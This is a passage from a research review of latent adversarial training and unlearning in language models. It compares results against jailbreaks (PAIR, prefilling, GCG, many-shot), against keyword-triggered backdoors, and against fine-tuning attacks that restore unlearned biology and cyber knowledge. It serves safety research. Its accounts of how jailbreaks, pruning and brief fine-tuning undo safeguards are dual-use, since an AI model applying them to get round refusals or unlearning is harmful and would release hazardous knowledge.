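It is harder to show that abstraction makes LAT work. If it does, LAT should do best in the layers where abstract representations are most developed. In Casper and colleagues' image classifier, the adversary acted close to the output, and LAT's largest gains came there. But in their language models the best layers were early ones, before the network has formed many abstract concepts. Perhaps early perturbations work well because they pass through all the later layers and train them too. Token embeddings come earlier still, so it would be useful to test whether LAT improves on training with embedding perturbations alone.

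### Whether resistance requires removal

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that LAT helps remove the "neural circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviors". They reason that as long as this circuitry works, the adversary can activate it and keep the loss high.

This is the weakest step, because a model can lower the loss in other ways. It might leave the circuitry intact and make refusal so strong that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can't overturn it.

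The model might also enlarge its activations. Layers in models such as Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a perturbation's effect depends on its size relative to the activation. Doubling an activation's length from 60 to 120 would shrink a perturbation of length 6 from 10% of the activation to 5%, roughly halving the adversary's influence without removing anything from the model. The benign loss wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it only penalizes changes that affect ordinary answers.

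Withstanding the adversary is therefore consistent with removal but doesn't require it. Whether LAT does remove anything is an empirical question.

### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on plain harmful requests, then tested it with direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. PAIR uses another language model to keep rewording the request. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings of tokens that make the model comply. The many-shot attack, which the researchers combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

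The table below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs per method. "Embedding" means refusal training with adversarial perturbations of the token embeddings, and the last column adds LAT to that.

| Attack | Released model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding | Embedding and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
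| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of LAT, and it is very small. Averaged over all six rows, the success rate falls from 11.2% with refusal training to 1.7% with embedding perturbations and 1.1% with LAT. Only the difference for GCG exceeds twice its standard error. For PAIR, prefilling and AutoPrompt, the differences are smaller than their standard errors.

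Embedding perturbations had already brought most of the rates close to zero, so LAT had little room to show a benefit. LAT also lowered the model's conversational score on MT-Bench from 0.622 to 0.586, although the model's MMLU score and its willingness to answer harmless requests rose slightly.

The results do show that embedding training and LAT carry over to new attacks. R2D2 trains against GCG, and it does best against GCG and AutoPrompt, which work in similar ways. Embedding training and LAT use none of these attacks in training, yet both do better than R2D2 against PAIR and prefilling. But embedding training provides most of this benefit without LAT, so the benefit can't be evidence that perturbing deeper layers matters.

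For Llama-3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training with refusal training plus both kinds of perturbation. Adding the perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and that of prefilling from 13.5% to 6.8%, while the MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. These improvements are larger, but they didn't test embedding perturbations alone, and the Llama-2 results suggest that those may account for much of the gain. The improvement against PAIR is also smaller when measured from the released model, which PAIR defeated 8.9% of the time, because plain refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR.

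The absolute rates depend on the grader. For the embedding-trained Llama-2 model, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time according to one automatic grader and 17.7% according to another. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar patterns with both graders, but estimate that in some cases most of the successes counted by the stricter one may be false positives. They could also still jailbreak the Llama-3 model manually, for instance by presenting a request as curiosity about a history lesson.

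### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The backdoor (or trojan) experiment supports the view much more strongly. Rando and others had built five language models that answer harmful requests when a secret keyword appears in the prompt and otherwise behave harmlessly. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove these backdoors without using the keywords.

They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. With LAT, the model's loss for a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ is

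$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the weights of a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model favours the harmless answer more than the reference model does. The adversary uses the same formula with the two answers swapped, and perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. To keep training stable, the researchers alternated this training with ordinary DPO on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

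They trained each model for 1,024 steps, with and without LAT. They repeated the experiment with proxy triggers, which are guesses at the trigger keywords made by a red team (people who attack a model to find its flaws). Rando and others' reward model then scored the answers to prompts that contained the real trigger, with higher scores for safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT, proxy triggers |
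|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |

LAT helped in every case, usually by a wide margin. DPO alone left most of the backdoors working even with the proxy triggers, and it made the first one slightly worse. (Sheshadri and colleagues list exactly −4.343 for DPO on both of the last two models. One of these could be a copying error, but the overall result doesn't depend on it.)

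LAT did not completely remove the backdoors, though. Without the trigger, the models trained with LAT scored 3.9 on average, so the trigger still lowered their score by about 2 points, compared with 11.5 points before training. By this measure, LAT removed about 83% of the trigger's effect, while DPO alone removed about 11%. The ILoveAppleJuice trigger still lowered the score by almost 4 points after LAT.

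Side effects were small. Compared with DPO alone, LAT lowered the MMLU score by one point or less in nine of the ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

Success against an unknown trigger is better evidence of a general change than success against a known attack. When training includes the attack, the model may learn only to recognize it. If training never paired the word "CalatheaOrnata" with a harmless answer, the model can't have learned a special harmless response to it. Training must have altered something that the trigger relies on, or made the preference for harmless answers strong enough to override it. DPO used the same preference data and mostly failed against the trigger, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

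Sheshadri and colleagues didn't compare LAT with training against embedding perturbations, which had beaten LAT in one of Casper and colleagues' two trojan experiments on Llama-2. The large gain therefore might not require perturbing activations deep in the network.

The developer also needs to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues used examples of harmful answers in training, and the backdoors also produced harmful answers. A developer who doesn't know whether a model will write insecure code or give dangerous advice has no obvious target for the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after models that Hubinger and others trained to misbehave on a particular cue and that kept the behaviour through safety training.

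In a third experiment, on making Llama-2 7B forget the Harry Potter books, the benefit of LAT also carried over to new questions. Sheshadri and colleagues scored how familiar the model still seemed with the books. In Spanish, the original model scored 0.683, their unlearning method lowered this to 0.038, and adding LAT lowered it to 0.012. When the prompt included a summary of the books, LAT lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039. The MMLU score fell from 0.456 to 0.439.

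### From new prompts to changed weights

None of these three experiments tests resistance to further training. In each one, the weights stay fixed after LAT, and the attacker controls only the text the model reads (including, with prefilling, the start of its answer). A jailbreak or a trigger works by changing the model's activations, which is the kind of disturbance LAT trains against, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those activations.

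A model could do well in tests with unknown triggers and new jailbreaks even if its safety training were easy to reverse. Suppose that LAT taught it to refuse harmful requests very firmly near the end of its computation, whatever else the prompt contained. The refusal would hold in these tests, but the model would still have the harmful knowledge, and a little fine-tuning might be enough to disable the refusal. Good results on new prompts are therefore evidence that the refusal generalizes across prompts, but not that it would survive fine-tuning.

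Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis about removing circuitry, and they leave the study of the mechanisms to future work. In a separate test on models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity, they found that LAT slowed relearning.

### What the view predicts

If LAT removes the knowledge targeted for unlearning, training on two passages shouldn't restore answers about subjects that the passages don't cover. With more data, the model should relearn the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. LAT's advantage over ordinary unlearning should last as the attacker trains for longer. If the advantage disappears after a few hundred steps, LAT probably made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

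For refusal, the prediction depends on what LAT has changed. If it has removed the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, directional ablation might stop the model from refusing, but the answers should be poor. An attacker using harmful fine-tuning would have to teach the model both to comply and what to say. A weaker version of the view is that LAT leaves these mechanisms intact but makes refusal depend on more than one direction. The model should then keep refusing after ablation, even when the attacker computes the direction from the LAT-trained model. Using a direction from the original model would be too easy a test, because training may only have moved refusal to a different direction.

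Researchers can also look for these changes inside the model. If LAT removes unlearned knowledge and backdoors, probes should no longer be able to recover the knowledge from the activations at any layer, and the components that carried out a backdoor should stay inactive when its trigger appears. If LAT only makes refusal more robust, those components should still work, and the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests should differ along more directions than before.

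## The case that it only raises the attacker's cost

Sceptics accept much of the reasoning behind LAT, including that ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress capabilities without removing them. But LAT is itself a short round of fine-tuning after a very long pretraining, so they see little reason to expect a different outcome. They think an attacker may need more examples or training steps but will still recover the same capabilities. Most of the evidence for this view comes from other methods, so it applies to LAT only by analogy.

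### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* whether fine-tuning changes a model's capabilities or only how the model uses them. They worked mainly with small transformers on artificial tasks because they knew exactly which capabilities those models started with.

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only b, often on strings with exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one. After this fine-tuning, it could no longer report the number of a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. If $f$ is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is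 a small change confined to a few components, which they call a wrapper.

The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, some of the old information faded from the activations.

A second experiment is closer to unlearning. Jain and colleagues pretrained language models on simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen a twist. Before that training, four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so a quick return to writing twists proves little for those four. The other two started at the same rate as the control, and the table shows the percentage of their stories that contained a twist.

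| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away (higher learning rate) | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away (lower learning rate) | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster, as the wrapper view predicts. But the figures are rough. Nearly all the percentages for the seven models are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories.

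None of these models was trained against an adversary. Jain and colleagues call for methods that change capabilities more substantially than fine-tuning does, and LAT's developers could fairly say they are attempting this.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Experiments on larger models soon suggested the same thing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP. One version was trained with RMU and another with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to disprefer the answers it should forget. The third was only trained to refuse questions on the same topics, using DPO. The researchers counted whichever of the four options had the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't hide retained knowledge. They then fine-tuned each version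 on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and doesn't overlap with the forget set.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after 10 examples | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

With 1,000 examples, all three recovered completely. As in the two-passage test, ten texts can't have supplied the answers. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights without any training also raised its score to 54.0%.

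The model trained with RMU recovered more than the one given plain refusal training, even though RMU is meant to be stronger. This may be partly because RMU was gentler. It lowered the general MMLU score by one point, while refusal training lowered it by more than eight.

These attacks were deliberately small because training on a lot of related material may simply teach the model the answers again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made more training possible by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed the facts, this retraining shouldn't have helped with the ones held back.

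After retraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, whether Deeb and Roger had used RMU, gradient difference or training on incorrect answers to unlearn them. Their measure divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it gives some credit for guessing. If the original scored 70% and unlearning had lowered this to 25%, an 88% recovery would mean a score of 61.6%, which closes 81% of the gap. Harsher unlearning made little difference. Accuracy on the held-back years remained high after retraining even when they let RMU lower the score to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep.

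The one exception was a set of random birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. This fits the wrapper view rather well, since facts added by fine-tuning may sit in a thin layer that more fine-tuning can remove. But it is a single dataset, and RMU still failed on it. Tests on freshly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge, which models acquire in pretraining.

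Newer methods have the same problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced K-FADE, which looks for the change in weights that most reduces the probability of forget-set text for a given change in the model's other predictions. K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and disturbed unrelated answers less than RMU or ELM, another unlearning method, did. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all three unlearned models for 200 steps of eight examples each. They tried Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers and a small part of the forget set.

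Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. Wikipedia text alone was enough to return the RMU and ELM models to their original score. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text best but did not withstand the biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested, which did not include LAT, is robust to fine-tuning.

### Why a bounded defence moves a threshold

The case for LAT rests on the claim that ordinary training stops driving deeper changes once the loss is low. Sceptics can argue that the same applies to LAT. Once the model gives the wanted answer under every perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that the adversary can find, the loss is low again and training stops driving deeper changes. LAT may therefore change the model more deeply than ordinary training does, but only as deeply as is needed to resist perturbations of that length.

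A related method makes the limit explicit. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, perturb the attention heads most involved in harmful knowledge (a head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). They look for a form of unlearning that stays stable inside a ball:

$$\lVert h - h_0 \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $h_0$ is the original unlearning direction. The reported tests, with up to 50 fine-tuning examples, show better resistance than RMU, NPO and DPO. The condition gives no guarantee outside the ball, and an attacker with 5,000 examples may well leave it.

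The bound on activations carries over to weight changes only under demanding conditions, but suppose that it did so perfectly. There would still be a ceiling. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, which have the unwanted capability, and $\theta_{\text{def}}$ the weights after the defence. If the defence withstands every weight change of length up to $r$, then

$$r < \lVert \theta_{\text{def}} - \theta^* \rVert$$

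because a longer reach would include the original model. So no defence can guarantee protection beyond the distance that its own training moved the weights. If that distance is 10 and an attacker's training step covers 0.05, the straight path back takes 200 steps (both figures are made up).

Attackers usually don't know where $\theta^*$ is, and their training may not move directly towards it. They don't have to return to that exact point, however, and other weights that restore the capability may be much closer. The ceiling therefore rules out an unlimited guarantee, but a defence could still make such weights hard to find.

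The main dispute is whether these defences do more than make attacks take more effort, and the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which tries to block harmful fine-tuning by adding noise to the model's representations of harmful material. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they got accuracy as high from fine-tuning the RepNoise model as from fine-tuning the original.

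A single method's measured resistance can also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Tian and Zhou brought an RMU version of Zephyr-7B back to 48.4% on WMDP biology with ten forget-set examples. The best result reported in the 2024 comparison of RMU, NPO and DPO was 62.4%, with only five examples. Differences in set-up may account for part of this gap, but a single attack recipe is a weak test of a defence.

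### Removing knowledge and protecting a refusal

Researchers often discuss unlearning and refusal together, but the sceptical claim means something different for each.

For unlearning, the standard is the model that never saw the data, and Deeb and Roger put it in terms of information. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if and only if

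$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which surveys work up to mid-2026, finds no method among those it reviews that matches a model retrained without the data.

Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data does not guarantee that unlearning will survive further training. McKinney and colleagues also tested K-FADE on facts about invented authors, and a statistical test found no clear difference between its answers and those of a model that had never seen those authors (p = 0.87 when forgetting 5% of the authors, 0.85 when forgetting 10%). The model had learned those facts in fine-tuning, which is the easier case. On WMDP, where the knowledge came from pretraining,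 K-FADE failed as soon as the model was trained further.

Even after perfect removal, an attacker can teach the model the knowledge from scratch, so in a loose sense perfect removal also only raises the attacker's cost. Sceptics of unlearning therefore have to make a more specific claim, that recovering the knowledge still takes much less effort than learning it anew. This is an empirical claim that a good enough method could prove wrong.

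Refusal has no such standard. The model keeps the harmful knowledge by design, and training protects only the refusal to share it. A model that never learned to refuse is not a useful comparison, because it already complies. If the standard were that restoring compliance must take as much training as teaching the harmful material from scratch, only a model that had lost the material would meet it, and that model's refusals would add little.

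A model often can't stay useful without the knowledge an attacker wants. For example, a model that can explain how to recognize a phishing email already has most of the knowledge needed to write one. An attacker only has to change how the model uses that knowledge, and a few examples may be enough to do so. Refusal can therefore be made harder to remove but not impossible to remove, which makes the sceptical view close to true by definition. It is more useful to ask how much resistance a defence provides and against which attackers.

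### When a higher cost is worth having

Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to access may suffice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, however, lists true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the attacker accesses the model.

Making attacks harder helps most in a monitored fine-tuning service, where the provider can inspect the training data, limit the number of steps and close an account. A filter for harmful text would not have caught the Wikipedia articles that undid RMU. Biology papers undid K-FADE more readily than Wikipedia text did, so an attacker who wanted a full recovery would have had to upload something more revealing. Even modest resistance is useful against customers who weaken a model by accident, because they aren't searching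 for the best attack.

The provider can also unlearn again before serving the model, as Li and colleagues suggested. McKinney and colleagues did this by storing the weight change that unlearning had made and adding it again after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This lowered the biology score again, even for models fine-tuned directly on forget-set text. It worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. The defence doesn't have to survive every attack, because the provider can easily restore it this way.

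An unskilled user with a copy of the weights may give up when a standard recipe fails. A wide search over training settings defeated RepNoise, but such a search takes patience and some experience. This protection lasts only until someone publishes settings that work.

Published weights are the hardest to defend, because one successful attacker can share the result with everyone. Suppose a defence raises the cost of recovery from \$5 to \$500. A lone user may decide against it, but if one person pays and 10,000 others download the result, the cost is five cents each. The defence also cannot raise an attacker's cost above that of the nearest substitute. If the developer has also published the original weights, or a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that instead. A higher cost may still delay them somewhat. McKinney and colleagues say that their own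 method does not effectively defend open-weight models.

### The recovery curves to expect

Suppose that someone plots the recovered score against the number of training steps, for a model with ordinary unlearning and for one with LAT added. If the sceptics are right, the second curve should look like the first, only stretched to the right. Let $R_0(n)$ be the score of the ordinary unlearned model after $n$ steps. If LAT multiplies the training needed by some factor $k$, then

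$$R_{\text{LAT}}(n) \approx R_0(n/k)$$

With $k = 5$, a score that the ordinary model reaches in 10 steps takes 50 with LAT. If the ordinary model's score levels off after 50 steps, the LAT model's levels off at the same height after about 250. A test that stops at 50 steps would show a large benefit, and one that runs to 500 would show none.

The factor $k$ should also shrink as the attacker tries more learning rates and kinds of data. Facts that the attacker never trained on should come back along with those it did train on. To remove refusal, the attacker may need more examples of compliance, but the attack should eventually succeed as often as it would without LAT, and the answers should be as useful.

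A gap on held-back facts that lasted through long, well-tuned training would be strong evidence against the view. It would not be conclusive because, as Deeb and Roger point out, each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, and retraining on some facts would then fail to uncover the others.

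## Does unlearned knowledge stay away under further training?

Two experiments have tested RMU with and without LAT against relearning, with opposite results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that less knowledge came back when they added LAT. Che and colleagues later tested the same combination against a harder set of attacks and found that it did slightly worse than RMU alone.

### Two documents and twenty steps

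Sheshadri and colleagues used gradient ascent or RMU, with and without LAT, to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the biology and cyber subjects in WMDP. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cyber. They repeated every run with three random seeds. They then trained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two forget-set documents, tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and kept the highest score.

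The table shows those scores in percent, with standard errors.

| Unlearning method and subject | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 3.8 |
| Gradient ascent, cyber | 42.2 ± 0.9 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU, biology | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 |
| RMU, cyber | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it.

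All four comparisons favour LAT, but none of the differences reaches twice its standard error. For RMU on biology, the difference is 7.3 points with a standard error of about 9. Four results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, though the standard errors are rough because there are only three seeds.

A bigger problem is that the models had different scores before the attack. RMU had lowered the cyber score to 28.4% without LAT and to 24.4% with it, and the attack then added 6.6 points in both cases. The LAT model regained a smaller share of its lost score (35% against 45%) only because it had lost more. With gradient ascent on biology, the score rose from 37.4% to 63.0% without LAT and from 26.9% to 55.4% with it, so the LAT model regained slightly more points.

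In these two comparisons, LAT made the unlearning deeper, but the attack restored about as much as before, which isn't quite the same as slower relearning. Because 24.4% is already at the level of guessing, the score can't measure any further suppression of the knowledge. But if LAT had suppressed the knowledge well beyond that point, the same small attack should have gained fewer points, because part of its effect would have gone into reversing the extra suppression before the score could rise.

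Deeper unlearning still has some value, because an attacker who stops after 20 steps ends up with a worse model. With gradient ascent, LAT made the unlearning deeper without doing more damage to general ability. With RMU, it lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a test built from human exams. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't check whether training plain RMU a little harder would have made the unlearning equally deep with the same loss of general ability.

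### A harder set of attacks

Che and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology with eight different methods and attacked each result in eleven ways. Five attacks worked through the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- adding an optimized vector to the token embeddings
- adding one to the activations at layer 5
- pruning 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning small adapters on ordinary Wikipedia text
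- fine-tuning small adapters on biology papers
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Attacks that used a prompt or a perturbation had to use the same one for every question. A perturbation fitted to a single question could force the right answer even if the model lacked the knowledge, whereas one that works on every question has to draw on knowledge stored in the model.

The original model scored 0.70 on WMDP biology and 0.78 on MT-Bench. The share in the table is calculated from Che and colleagues' rounded scores. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. PB&J removes selected directions from the activations.

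| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share of gap recovered by tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
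| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.78 |

LAT didn't help here. It left the model with a higher score before the attack and a higher score after it.

Fine-tuning was the most damaging kind of attack. Che and colleagues report that it reversed unlearning within 16 steps. They write that all their fine-tuning stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. Even a single training step, on 64 passages of harmless biology, raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. That step can't have taught the models the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

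The benchmark also provides evidence about the central hope behind LAT, that training against perturbed activations prepares a model for changes to its weights. Che and colleagues compared how well 65 unlearned models withstood each attack. Their analysis suggests that the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology differ from all the other attacks, including activation perturbations. Success rates for activation and embedding perturbations correlated with those for prompt attacks. Fine-tuning was usually stronger than either, and it matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. A model that resists activation perturbations may therefore still be vulnerable to a few steps of fine-tuning, as one would expect if LAT mostly protects against prompts.

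### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments disagree less than the percentages suggest. In Che and colleagues' test, tampering raised the plain RMU model's score by 31 points and the LAT model's by 32. In Sheshadri and colleagues' cyber test, the two gains were equal. The experiments differ in the scores before tampering, when the LAT model scored lower than the plain RMU model in one and higher in the other.

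The most likely explanation for this is tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over perturbation bounds and layers to get LAT working. Che and colleagues chose settings so that each method would progress gradually over eight checkpoints and finish with a good unlearning score. They list the same values for RMU with and without LAT, and list no perturbation bound. Because the adversary works against the unlearning, a LAT run with the same settings may have unlearned less. Che and colleagues' RMU settings also differ from those Sheshadri and colleagues took from Li and colleagues. The scale $c$ of the random vector was 20 instead of 6.5, and the weight on the retain loss was 90 instead of 1,200.

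Che and colleagues also had to choose which of the eight checkpoints to report. They took the one with the highest value of

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP score}) - (\text{drop in general ability})}{0.70 - 0.25}$$

where 0.25 is the score from guessing, and general ability is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half and MMLU and AGIEval for a quarter each. For RMU this gives $(0.44 - 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$, and for RMU with LAT $(0.38 - 0.05)/0.45 = 0.73$. The formula is sensible, but resistance to attack plays no part in it. A later LAT checkpoint with a worse score might have been harder to reverse.

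The table also reports only one checkpoint per method, with no spread over seeds. In Sheshadri and colleagues' biology test, RMU had a standard error of 5.8 points over three seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points across single runs. If Llama-3 results vary by a similar amount, a 7-point difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

Differences in attack strength could also explain the conflicting results, if LAT only delays recovery, as the sceptics predict. Che and colleagues took the best of several recipes with up to 400 examples, while Sheshadri and colleagues used one recipe with two examples. But this is only a guess, because neither experiment tested the same models across a range of attack strengths.

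Stephen Casper and Aidan Ewart, who helped develop LAT, co-wrote both papers, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the less favorable result. Together, the experiments give weak evidence that well-tuned LAT leaves an attacker with a lower score after a very small attack, but no good evidence that it slows recovery.

### TAR, which resisted by barely working

One method in the benchmark did hold. TAR applies the min-max idea to fine-tuning itself. At each training step it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Che and colleagues ran it for 200 steps with 16 simulated attack steps in each. By their count, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks then raised the biology score by more than ten points. (Their summary table puts the largest rise at eight.)

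However, the model was hardly usable. It lost its fluency, its MMLU score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, and its unlearning score was 0.09 out of 1. Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable, since a model too damaged to write is unlikely to answer questions after a little training.

Damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance to relearning. The gradient-difference model was just as damaged, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and it still recovered 93% of its lost biology score. Something in TAR's training must have contributed, but it is unknown whether a working model can have the same resistance. A fair test would also check whether TAR models still learn unrelated material at a normal speed.

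### Evidence that stops at the prompt

Two other LAT unlearning results often count in the method's favour, but neither involves any further training.

In the Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues started from a method by Eldan and Russinovich that rewrites the books with generic names and places and trains the model on the result. They added a term that makes the original text less probable, and then added LAT. LAT lowered the familiarity score under jailbreak prompts from 0.066 to 0.034, and also lowered it for Spanish questions and for prompts with a summary. It made no real difference when the prompt contained passages from the books (0.032 against 0.028). Some of the gain comes from a weak baseline. With a summary in the prompt, the modified method without LAT scored 0.116, worse than the original method's 0.071. Nobody then fine-tuned these models to test whether their knowledge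 of Harry Potter returned.

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025), Yuan, Jin and colleagues drew on Casper and colleagues' work to develop latent adversarial unlearning. It adds the same min-max scheme, with one perturbation at layer 4 and six search steps, to gradient ascent and to NPO. They tested it on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget particular real-world subjects, such as J. K. Rowling, while keeping what it knows about neighbouring ones.

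Adding the latent adversary to NPO made the unlearning deeper. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally scored 76.9 on questions about the subjects to forget, measured by how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. NPO alone lowered this to 40.3, and NPO with the latent adversary lowered it to 15.5. The adversary also lowered the score on neighbouring subjects, from 75.1 with plain NPO to 63.3. Yuan and colleagues then searched for nonsense suffixes that would bring the knowledge back. These raised the scores of the ordinary unlearned models nearly twice as much as those of the adversarially trained ones.

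The paper has no relearning test, so its results can't distinguish removal from suppression. They do help with the earlier question of whether the adversary needs to act inside the network. When Yuan and colleagues moved the perturbation from layer to layer in one unlearned model, early layers worked best, and perturbing the token embeddings didn't help. Depth seems to matter for unlearning, at least, which the jailbreak results couldn't show. But adding a small random perturbation, with no adversarial search, also improved on ordinary NPO. Some of LAT's benefit may therefore come from training with noise rather than from searching for the worst case.

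### Perturbing the weights instead

If relearning changes the weights, a defence can practise on the weights directly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). With $\ell_f$ as the forget loss, $\ell_r$ as the retain loss and $\lambda$ as the balance between them, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

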